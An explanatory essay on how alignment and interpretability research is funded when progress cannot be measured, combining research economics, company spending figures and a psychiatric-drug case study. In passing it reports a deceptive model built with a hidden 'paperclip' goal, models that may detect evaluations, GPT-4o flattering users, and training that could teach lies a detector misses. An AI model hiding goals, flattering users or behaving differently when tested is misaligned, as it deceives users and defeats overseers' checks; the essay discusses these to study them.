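# Paying for AI alignment and interpretability research when progress cannot yet be measured

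## What it means to lack a validated measure of progress

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. The two overlap because a developer who could read a model's inner workings could use them, as well as its outputs, to check what the model has learned to pursue. Companies, foundations and governments pay for both, but they have no agreed way to tell how much progress the money has bought, which makes it hard to decide who should pay and how much.

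A typical alignment question is whether ordinary safety training removes a hidden goal from a model. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, planned an experiment on this in 2023. His team would build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Its public goal would be to give helpful, harmless answers, but it would also have a private goal, unknown to users, of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and see whether the private goal survived. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, pointed out that the training might remove crude deception. Hubinger agreed, but added that if the deception vanished, the team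 might just not have tried hard enough to produce it.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 is 2. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers worked this out only afterwards, even though they knew the right answer to every sum. Nobody has a similar set of known answers for how a large commercial model will behave in a situation that no one has tried.

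### Target, distance and validation

The complaint that safety research "has no measure of progress" conflates three problems. A funder may not have defined what would count as success. A funder who has defined it may have no way to measure how far away it is. And a funder who has a measurement may have no evidence that it predicts the real outcome. This third problem is the lack of a validated measure, meaning one that evidence has shown to track the outcome people care about.

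Interpretability has a better-defined target than its reputation suggests. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as finer control. This definition is still loose, because a researcher who can steer a model but not predict its behaviour has arguably met it. Alignment's target, "what developers and users intend", is vaguer because it doesn't specify whose intention takes priority when the two conflict, or how rare failures must be for the problem to count as solved.

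Distance is where interpretability researchers disagree most openly. They can test a claim about a circuit, a group of components that together do some job inside the network, by interfering with those components and watching what changes. But *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that branch of statistics, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. It proposes borrowing from regression, where the quantity R² gives the share of variation that a model explains:

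R² = 1 − (unexplained variation ÷ total variation)

A circuit that scored 0.9 on such a scale would account for nine tenths of the variation in the network's behaviour on the inputs tested. The score would be a real measure of distance, but it would not help with validation, because the missing tenth might contain the one behaviour that matters and the score would be weak evidence about inputs outside the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers its own five-dimension framework for evaluating interpretability claims, and still lists evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

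An unvalidated number can look like evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use. It concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way they were framed. The subject was AI's ability to automate research, not alignment, but an alignment survey could fail in the same way.

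### How capability research gets its feedback

Researchers who work on making models more capable can quickly tell whether they are making progress. One common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete on its own. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports that this length rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR's tasks could then measure.

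Such benchmarks have faults too, such as running out of hard enough tasks. But a company doesn't have to rely on them alone, because customers provide a second check. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion in the same period of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If a model scored well but worked badly, sales would probably reflect it within months.

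Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company's prospectus attributes customer usage, and so revenue, to new models, but calls the returns on safety investment unclear. Anthropic also wrote that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure systems. It may be right, but sales figures are a better basis for setting next year's budget than a belief about the market.

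### Why safety measures are so hard to validate

To validate a measure, researchers need many cases in which they know both the measurement and the eventual outcome. Alignment researchers worry most about a system much more capable than today's acting against the people who run it, and no such system exists yet. Wang and Soni mention a report that an OpenAI model breached Australia's health-system database. An incident like that can help researchers check a measure on the models of 2026, but nobody can know in advance whether the same measure would classify later models correctly.

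Unlike a car in a crash test, a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Wang and Soni, calls models' potential awareness of evaluation "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If a developer changes the training and then sees fewer deceptive answers, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at recognizing tests. The scores would look the same either way. Much of the appeal of interpretability is that it might distinguish these cases by examining the model's internals. But interpretability tools need validating too, and for that researchers need models with hidden flaws they already know about. Auditing games are an attempt to provide such models. One team plants a flaw in a model, and other teams look for it.

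Then there is rarity. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion decisions by the company's own AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Assume for the sake of argument that every block marks a real failure and that failures occur independently. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing even one failure must then run *n* decisions, where

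(1 − 1/47,000)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives an *n* of about 141,000. Showing that a new training method halves the rate takes far more, something like two million decisions from each version of the model at the usual statistical standards. Anthropic's agents get through that many in a few hours, so for small and frequent failures sheer volume can solve the problem. It cannot for the rest. The count of blocks leaves out whatever the monitor missed, and the failure people fear most might happen only once.

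### Proxy tasks, surrogate endpoints and Goodhart's law

Researchers who cannot test a goal directly use a proxy task, which stands in for the goal and can be scored today. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one from April 2026, a safety research problem scored by the share of a performance gap that a researcher closed. Nine Claude agents working in parallel closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This comparison was possible only because someone had picked a problem with a score. The 97% does not measure how much safer a future system becomes when agents close that gap.

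Medicine has long made a similar substitution. A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement, such as a scan or a blood test, that doctors and regulators accept in place of the final health outcome. Blood pressure can stand in for strokes because long trials recorded both and found that drugs that lowered blood pressure also prevented strokes. A plausible theory is not enough to validate a surrogate. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, reasonably believing that these preceded sudden death. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but a large trial then found that patients taking them died more often than patients on a placebo. An alignment proxy task today resembles the heartbeat measure before that trial. The theory behind it may be sound, but nobody has the outcome data to test it, and collecting that data could mean waiting for the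 harm that alignment research is meant to prevent.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking its goal once people optimise for the measure, so even a validated measure can lose its validity. Suppose a detector reads a model's internal activity and successfully flags lies. If developers then train the model until the detector stops flagging anything, the training rewards honesty, but it equally rewards any lie the detector misses. A funder who pays by results on a proxy task puts the same pressure on researchers.

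### The case that interpretability already works

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), a Stanford linguist and computer scientist, rejects the view that interpretability is an immature field with little to show. Some sceptics think neural networks are beyond understanding. Potts replies that people designed and built these networks, so they ought to be easier to study than living things, which biologists continue to study. Other sceptics say the field has produced no improvements, and Potts lists several. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing what an image network responds to, and used it to find a classifier that beat the existing ones on ImageNet, then the standard test. The discovery of induction heads, components that spot a repeated pattern and continue it, led to better designs for state space models, an alternative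 to the architecture behind most language models. Work on register tokens improved image models.

Potts also argues that every major innovation in AI grew out of careful analysis of how networks learn, and that such analysis is interpretability even when it is informal. This argument is weaker than the list because it defines interpretability so broadly that almost any close study of a model counts. That doesn't help a funder decide whether to support an interpretability team in particular.

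The list is good evidence that studying a network's internals can be useful. But most of the gains on it are in performance, and people can count them because they already had a way to measure performance. On safety, Potts concedes the sceptics' point and calls it their hardest-hitting one. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users to an extreme degree in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning or guided the fix. Potts adds that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risk should put massive effort into adversarial testing of behaviour now, and make a serious long-term investment in interpretability for when those tests start to fail.

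That was in August 2025. In a November 2026 survey on whether understanding how models work makes them safer, Barez and colleagues still call it unclear whether current methods are suited to the failures that behavioural tests miss. So "immature" fairly describes interpretability's safety record, but not the field as a whole.

### Who pays now

Company teams do much of the work, and their budgets are the hardest to see. Wang and Soni note that Anthropic does not disclose in its prospectus what it spends on safety research. The closest available substitute is safety's share of computing power, one of the metrics Anthropic introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint reports that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in one sample week in July. Business Today's *Anthropic says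 Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company considers this figure conservative, and also an imperfect gauge because some safety research depends more on people than on machines.

The Indian Express puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. If all of that had gone to research, 6% would be about $540 million, which is a rough ceiling on spending on safety computing. The true figure is probably well below that, because much of the $8.95 billion pays for running Claude for customers. Neither number includes salaries. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

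Foundations are more open. The best recent count is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose rows add up to roughly $550 million in grants for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for most of both totals, with $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Its money comes mainly from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the big donors have been in the field for years.

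The 2026 total is especially uncertain. The $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is double the figure for the first half of the year. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is also an estimate. Some money is counted twice, when one funder gives through another. The totals cover AI safety broadly, including policy work, training programmes and career grants, so only part of the money goes to alignment and interpretability research, and the bulletin does not show how much.

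Governments also pay, through dedicated funds such as the UK's Alignment Project, whose first call for proposals offered a little over £15 million pooled from governments, companies and philanthropists. Spending by the three groups is hard to add up because the available figures are a share of computing power, a table of best guesses and a pooled fund that already includes some of the other two groups' money. Total spending on AI safety in 2026 very likely exceeds $1 billion, but there is no reliable total for alignment and interpretability alone.

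## The economics of research whose progress is hard to see

A spending total doesn't show whether the spending is too low. A billion dollars a year might be enough if the companies that build AI had good private reasons to pay for as much alignment research as society needs. Since the late 1950s, economists have doubted that firms fund as much basic research of any kind as society needs, for two reasons. A firm may be unable to capture enough of the value of its research, and it may be unable to tell in time whether the research is working. A better measure of progress would help with the second problem but might not help with the first.

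### Why firms underfund basic research

Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, set out the argument in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A firm funds a project when it expects to earn more than the project costs, while society gains whenever the total benefits to everyone exceed the costs. These two tests often roughly agree when a firm improves its own product. They diverge for basic research, because nobody can predict what the work will find or whose business it will help. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave some birds a weak strain. They fell ill and recovered, and were then unharmed by a fresh culture that should have killed them. Pasteur dropped his original question to find out why. A poultry company that had funded his work would have captured very little of the value of the answer.

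In economics, a spillover is a benefit of research that goes to people who did not pay for it. Appropriability is the share of a discovery's value that the paying firm can keep. Nelson thought it depended heavily on the range of a firm's products, since an unexpected discovery is more likely to be useful to a company with many lines of business. He also pointed out that a firm worried about surviving the next few years will put a low value on a discovery that might pay off in fifteen.

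Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, reached a similar conclusion from the theory of markets. Research is risky, and no insurer will cover the risk in full, because a researcher who gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. A large company can insure itself by running many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution. Companies also struggle to capture the value of a discovery, because using it tends to reveal it and employees take what they know to their next job. Patents only partly help. Arrow imagined an inventor who shows by elaborate tests that a certain metal resists heat. The inventor might be able to charge people who use the metal. But a second inventor who learns of the result and tries chemically related metals has also used the information, and so has everyone who builds on the second inventor's results.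 No workable patent law would let the first inventor charge all of them.

Arrow's remaining reason is that information costs almost nothing to share once it exists. It is therefore best distributed free, but then the firm earns nothing from it. All these problems get worse as research becomes more basic, because basic research is mainly used as an input to more research.

Arrow also observed that a buyer can't judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay for it. He may instead rely on what similar information has been worth on average. Someone who funds alignment research is in a worse position, because he may not know what the results are worth even after reading them. Arrow advised starting many lines of research, since nobody can rank them with much confidence early on, and dropping the less promising ones as information comes in. This is sensible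 if that information arrives, but funders of alignment research may not get it.

Nelson expected broad firms with little competition to do the most research, while Arrow's calculations favoured competitive industries. Suppose an invention cuts production costs so far that a monopolist using it would earn 80. An outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry can collect the whole 80 in royalties, but a monopolist who already earns 50 gains only 30. This calculation assumes that inventors can keep the value of their work, and Arrow conceded that a monopolist might keep more of it. The history favours Nelson somewhat. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2021) found that in the 1920s and 1930s, large firms near the technological frontier in concentrated industries were more likely to invest in research, especially where American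 universities lagged. That investment seems to have led to novel patents and high market valuations. The leading AI companies look a good deal like those firms, which is a reason not to assume that underinvestment is inevitable.

Decades later, Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of what he had written but had two regrets. He and Arrow had assumed that people could express uncertainty as probabilities, when in many cases the researchers never imagined the path that events took. He had also come to dislike explaining universities and public laboratories as a response to market failure, because showing that markets do a job badly doesn't explain why some other institution does it well.

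This second regret matters for alignment research because proof that companies underfund it would not show that a government could choose better projects. Arrow recognized that a public funder has to decide how much to spend and how to keep the spending efficient, and he thought it could probably do no better than extrapolate from past rates of return. Without a validated measure, alignment research has no past rate of return to extrapolate from.

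### When rivals use the results

A firm can lose sales when its research helps a competitor, but it loses nothing when the research helps a stranger. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) traced the patents that cited 800,000 scientific publications by companies between 1980 and 2015. A citation in the firm's own patent suggested that it had used the research in its inventions, and a citation in a rival's patent suggested that the research had helped the rival. Firms produced more research when they used it themselves and less when their rivals did.

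In a 2020 draft of the paper, the three economists reported that citations by rivals had grown faster than citations by the firm itself, and suggested this might be connected to a broader shift in corporate laboratories from research to development. Patent citations are a rough record of how firms use published research. They show that an inventor drew on a publication, but not how much the firm that published it lost. They also miss any use that never reaches a patent, which probably includes most of what AI companies learn from one another's safety work.

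*Back to Basics*, an earlier study by the same three economists, examined the internal side of the trade-off in 4,736 firms from 1980 to 2006. Firms whose inventions built on their own science invested more in science. The economists interpreted this to mean that corporate scientists who want further funding need to show that their recent work is useful to the company's core inventions. A company can apply this test to alignment research without a validated measure of safety. But the test measures usefulness to the product, so research on failures that have not yet occurred in any product will tend to do badly on it.

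The usual remedy for spillovers is to fund the research publicly and let every firm use it. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that the results are more mixed than the classic argument suggests. People trained at universities helped firms innovate, but inventions from universities and public institutes tended to replace corporate inventions, and advances in abstract knowledge alone drew little or no response from firms. If AI companies behave like the others, a grant that produces only papers may change little inside them, while one that trains researchers they later hire could change more.

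### What a test of progress is worth

An invented example can separate the effect of low appropriability from the effect of not being able to see progress. Suppose a research programme costs 10 a year for four years and has a 20% chance of working. If it works, it is worth 120 to the firm that paid for it and 600 to society, including the firm's 120. If it fails, it is worth nothing. For simplicity, suppose also that the interest rate is zero and nobody minds risk.

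If the firm funds all four years blind, it spends 40 whatever happens:

Firm: 0.2 × 120 − 40 = −16

Society: 0.2 × 600 − 40 = +80

The firm declines, and society loses a programme worth having.

Now suppose that after the first year a perfect test shows whether the programme will work. The firm always spends the first 10, but it spends the other 30 only in the one case in five where the news is good. The expected cost falls to 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16, and the chance of success stays the same:

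Firm: 0.2 × 120 − 16 = +8

Society: 0.2 × 600 − 16 = +104

The firm will now pay for the programme itself. Nothing about spillovers has changed, and it still keeps only a fifth of the value.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test passes 80% of good programmes and 30% of bad ones, and the firm stops whenever a programme fails. The chance of a pass is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4, so the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22. The chance that the programme is good and also passes is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16:

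Firm: 0.16 × 120 − 22 = −2.8

Society: 0.16 × 600 − 22 = +74

| | Expected cost | Chance of success | Net to firm | Net to society | Share of social value the firm must keep to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded blind | 40 | 20% | −16 | +80 | 33% |
| Perfect test | 16 | 20% | +8 | +104 | 13% |
| Poor test | 22 | 16% | −2.8 | +74 | 23% |

The poor test makes the firm better off by 13.2 and society worse off by 6. The difference comes from the programmes that fail the test, which make up 60% of the total. One in fifteen of these is good (0.04 ÷ 0.6), and carrying on after a fail costs another 30. For the firm, a one-in-fifteen chance of 120 is worth 8, so it should stop. For society, the same chance of 600 is worth 40, so it should carry on. The harm to society therefore comes from a rule that stops the money whenever a programme fails, not from having the poor test.

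A company and a public funder would also want different tests. Write *s* for the share of good programmes that pass and *f* for the share of bad ones that pass. With the costs above, the results of stopping on a fail are:

Firm: 18*s* − 24*f* − 10

Society: 114*s* − 24*f* − 10

The firm cares somewhat more about catching bad programmes than about sparing good ones. If the test still passed 80% of good programmes, the firm would break even once the pass rate for bad ones (*f*) fell from 30% to about 18%. For society, sparing good programmes matters almost five times as much as catching bad ones. If *f* is 30%, stopping programmes that fail the test is better than funding without a test only if more than about 85% of good programmes pass.

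All of this assumes that the test's error rate is known, which requires validation. A plausible test might pass half of the good programmes and half of the bad ones, making it no more informative than a coin toss. Without validation, a funder who followed it would have no way of noticing that it left society with +35, less than half of what blind funding would have brought.

In the last column of the table, a firm that could keep a third of the social value would fund this programme without any measure of progress, while one that could keep only a tenth would reject it even with a perfect test. When a company drops a line of research, the scientists who lose their funding may be right to blame the missing measure, but low appropriability would produce the same decision.

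### How effort moves to whatever is measured

The example ignores that researchers may change what they do once they know about the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem for workers in general in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. Among other things, they wanted to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have a good, objective measure of output and the worker would respond to incentive pay.

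In their model a worker has several tasks and a limited amount of effort, and the employer sees a more or less noisy measure of each task. With two tasks, pay might look like this:

pay = fixed wage + *b*₁ × (measured output of task 1) + *b*₂ × (measured output of task 2)

If the worker finds both tasks equally tiring, he will shift his effort to whichever has the higher *b*. Suppose the employer can't measure task 2 at all, so *b*₂ must be zero. Any reward for task 1 then pulls effort away from task 2. An employer who needs both may do best to set *b*₁ to zero as well, paying a flat wage and relying on the worker's willingness to do a reasonable amount of each. In the standard example, paying teachers by their pupils' test scores will probably raise the scores, but it will also take time away from curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't cover.

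Rewarding task 1 can harm task 2 even if the measure of task 1 remains valid. Under Goodhart's law, by contrast, the measure itself becomes less valid. Suppose alignment researchers found a validated measure of how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests, but still had none for whether it conceals its goals. Companies could confidently reward work on refusals, and some of the people working on concealment would probably switch to it, so the new measure could set back research on concealment.

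To limit the damage, Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested putting easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, with strong incentives only in the first. For a company, this is an argument for a separate research team whose budget doesn't depend on product targets. Arrow had already observed that research contracts resemble hiring a professional, who promises his best judgement more than any specific result.

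### Tolerating early failure

A flat wage removes the pull towards the measured task, but it gives nobody a reason to try something difficult. Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) models this problem. In each of two periods, a worker can use a familiar method, try a new one that will probably fail, or shirk. If the new method works in the first period, he can use it again in the second, so an early experiment has value beyond its immediate result. Ordinary performance pay penalises a bad first period, which pushes the worker back to the familiar method. The contract that best encourages experiment tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for later success. Most of the incentive has to come from the later payment, because someone who shirked will also have failed early. Job security and prompt feedback also encourage experiment.

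Manso, Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Graff Zivin tested the idea on biologists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, funded people instead of projects for five years at a time, reviewed them leniently the first time, and gave those it dropped time to wind down. The typical grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lasted three to five years, was tied to a specific project, and was hard to renew without results. The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and depended mostly on NIH-style grants. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists in their earlier careers.

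The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers that ended up in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops, with 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. The increase in flops is the most useful result for judging the theory, because we would expect it if the scientists were taking bigger risks, but not if HHMI had simply picked better scientists.

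The study can't show how much of the effect came from tolerance. HHMI did not appoint people at random, and weighting can't correct for promise that a selection panel saw but a publication list did not show. HHMI also gave its researchers more money, not just more time. Manso's contract is harder to apply to alignment, because it postpones judgement but still requires someone to recognise success eventually. In biology, the economists could judge success from a decade of citations, in a field where other laboratories try to build on a result and find out whether it holds. A patient funder of alignment research might wait five years and be hardly better able to judge.

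### Surrogate endpoints and private money in cancer research

The best evidence that a measure can attract private investment comes from cancer drugs. A company usually files for a patent before it begins clinical trials, so the trials use up part of the patent's 20 years. A trial that has to show that patients live longer takes more time if those patients would have survived for years anyway, and each extra year of trial means one year less of protected sales. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, therefore predicts that companies will prefer to develop drugs for patients who will die soon, even where an earlier treatment would save more years of life.

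The three economists matched US data on survival, by type of cancer and how far it had spread, with a registry of clinical trials. Where the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there was 8.7% less investment in trials. This pattern could have other causes, for instance if doctors and patients care more about the most desperate cases. So the economists looked at blood cancers, for which regulators had long accepted surrogate endpoints based on blood counts and similar measurements, so that a company testing a leukaemia drug doesn't have to wait for deaths. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with less investment. The link between longer survival and lower investment was also stronger for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones, as one would expect if the delay in getting drugs to market was the cause. Budish and his colleagues estimated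 that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

This is fairly strong evidence that a missing measure can keep private money away and that an accepted one can bring it in, but it applies only partly to alignment. A firm with a successful cancer drug has a patent and many buyers, so appropriability was already high, and in terms of the worked example the firm needed only the test. Being able to patent and sell a drug doesn't guarantee investment either, since drug companies have retreated from psychiatry, where they could do both. The blood-count measures were also good enough for regulators to trust. A surrogate like the heartbeat measure of the 1980s would have attracted investment just as quickly, but in drugs that killed people.

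### Models of investment in AI safety

Arguments about AI safety usually adopt the classic reasoning almost unchanged. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, argues that no company can capture all the benefits of safety, but each bears the full cost of its own precautions. Every company and every country can therefore wait for others to pay. The paper adds that some safety research also makes AI more capable, a complication that Nelson and Arrow did not have to face. Sharing such research freely, as the public-good argument recommends, may also spread dangerous capabilities.

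Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, derives the incentives formally and gets a more mixed answer. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model lowers their costs but sometimes does something embarrassing, such as giving a customer bad legal advice, and the agency pays for the accident. Both the provider and the agencies can make accidents rarer by training on more safety data. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

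*a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *k* is the agency's own safety data and *n* is the provider's. The term *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the penalty for falling short of one, and β says how quickly more data helps. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's data fits the agency's needs less well than its own.

The agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, but this mostly shifts profit within the industry. The provider may spend too little. Its data helps every agency, and safer models let it charge higher fees, but it has to bargain over those fees and so recovers only part of the value it creates. In the version with subscription fees, while the agencies are still adding their own data, the provider collects a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ))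 of the data that would be best for the industry, where φ is its bargaining power. If φ and ρ are both one half, this fraction is a quarter. Tsoy suggests that subsidizing the provider could help close the gap. Minimum standards would also raise investment, though strict ones cut profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

These results apply to frequent, modest accidents, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. That exclusion matters because the formula assumes that accidents fall along a smooth, known curve as safety data grows, so everyone in the model already has a working measure of progress. The provider still underinvests, purely because of low appropriability.

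Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sets private incentives aside and asks where a regulator should find extra computing power for safety. The analysis starts with an AI company that puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The 5% is, if anything, slightly high, since the 6% that Anthropic measured was a share of its research computing alone. Any extra computing power for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also delays the finished system that customers are waiting for. In Gan's baseline, halving the computing power for research slows its pace by only about 30%.

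Whether it is cheaper to take the extra computing power from customers or from capability research depends on the share customers would get once rapid development ends. If that share would exceed 63.5%, finishing sooner is valuable to customers, so it is cheaper to take the computing power from them now. Below that, it is cheaper to take it from capability research. The threshold depends on the assumptions. One frontier company's 2026 accounts attribute at least 73% of its computing costs to uses other than serving paying customers, and on those figures capability research is the cheaper source in any case.

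If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, Gan calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety, with most of the shift early on, would reduce it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it would fall to 14%. Gan presents these figures as results of a scenario built from judgements about risk, not as estimates. They also depend on the assumption that safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reliably lowers later danger. Gan allows the regulator to be unsure how well safety research works when it commits to a fixed share, and finds that this uncertainty does little harm unless the safety work also speeds up capabilities. But the model assumes that the regulator can tell which work counts as safety research, which Gan acknowledges is hard in practice.

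### How far safety pays for itself

The obvious objection to the argument that companies underinvest is that customers want safe products. Anthropic made this point in its prospectus, and Tsoy's provider earns higher fees for a safer model even though it never pays for an accident itself. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains where the objection holds by distinguishing accidents that hurt a firm's own customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers who can see that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or leave. Made-up answers are the clearest case in AI. They annoy users and keep banks and other cautious buyers away, so a company that eliminated them would gain a large advantage over its rivals, and the work needs no subsidy. According to Trout, the same is true of much of the steady improvement to existing methods, including reinforcement learning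 from human feedback, which began as alignment research and is now central to how companies build their products.

A company that halves the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened can't show customers the improvement, and many of the victims would not be its customers anyway. Trout adds that exploratory safety research is mostly an upfront cost with large spillovers. Competition makes that cost harder to bear because each firm has fewer sales to spread it over.

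Trout cites a survey of machine-learning researchers as evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. In the survey, 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more. When the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many wanted more, but fewer wanted "much more". This is weak evidence because it measures what researchers prefer, not what companies spend. Trout also recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes and works for a company that insures AI risks, although the company did not fund the article. However, the distinction between catastrophes and other accidents doesn't depend on the survey, and it is consistent with Tsoy's decision to leave catastrophes out of a model of market incentives.

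Trout describes one private reason to pay for research on disasters. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators concluded that one careless company could ruin them all. They founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer now requires membership. In an industry like that, a company benefits when a rival adopts its safety research, the reverse of what Arora, Belenzon and Sheer found for ordinary science. AI companies may come to see themselves this way, but the nuclear operators did so only after an accident, and each company would still prefer the others to pay.

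Companies have good reasons to fund the safety work that their customers notice, and probably fund a lot of it. The same people can often do the safety work that customers never see. An engineer who knows how to train a model to stop inventing legal advice could also study whether it hides its goals, but only the first job helps sales. If Holmstrom and Milgrom are right that people shift their effort toward tasks whose results are measured and rewarded, a strong market for visible safety could draw researchers away from the less visible work.

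## Drug companies leave psychiatric research

In early 2010, GlaxoSmithKline and AstraZeneca, two of Europe's largest drug companies, announced that they would close much of their brain research. Both had earned billions from psychiatric drugs, so they knew that a patent would let them keep a good share of a new drug's value. But they could not reliably tell whether a new drug would work until late in development. Psychiatry is therefore a useful case for studying the effect of lacking a measure of progress, although that effect is harder to isolate because the companies' share of the value was also shrinking.

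### Who left, and by how much

Novartis announced in December 2011 that it would close its neuroscience facility in Basel. Merck, Pfizer and Sanofi also cut back. *Psychiatric Drug Development*, by the neuroscientist Steven Hyman (2013), reports that by 2013 GlaxoSmithKline had shut its psychiatric laboratories and AstraZeneca had replaced its internal research with small outside collaborations. The science writer Andy Extance reported that the number of brain-drug programmes at large companies fell by 52% between 2009 and 2014, and that almost every company made cuts. His count includes programmes for neurological diseases such as Alzheimer's as well as psychiatric ones.

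A second wave of companies left neuroscience at the end of the decade. Fierce Biotech's *Is there a future for pharma in neuro?* lists Pfizer's departure in 2018 and the closure of Amgen's neuroscience unit in 2019. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, was the main large company to keep investing heavily.

Fibiger (2012), in *Psychiatry, The Pharmaceutical Industry, and The Road to Better Therapeutics*, wrote that no psychiatric drug with a novel mechanism had reached the market in more than 30 years. Big Think's *Where Will the Next Prozac Come From?* cited 137 active research programmes as a reason not to see a crisis, but that count doesn't show how many of them were trying anything new.

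### How a missing measure makes failure expensive

Doctors diagnose depression from what patients report and how they behave, and no blood test or scan can confirm it. Two people with the same diagnosis may therefore have biologically different illnesses. Hyman said in *Q&A* (Ulrich, 2023) that many large trials of depression drugs had failed to show a convincing advantage over a placebo, even for drugs that eventually proved effective for some of the patients.

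Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a drug improves one patient in five by 5 points on a symptom scale and does nothing for the rest. The average benefit is then 1 point. The number of patients a trial needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect it is looking for:

patients needed ∝ 1 ÷ (average benefit)²

So a trial that enrols everyone needs about 25 times as many patients as one that enrols only those the drug can help. Running the smaller trial requires a test that identifies those patients.

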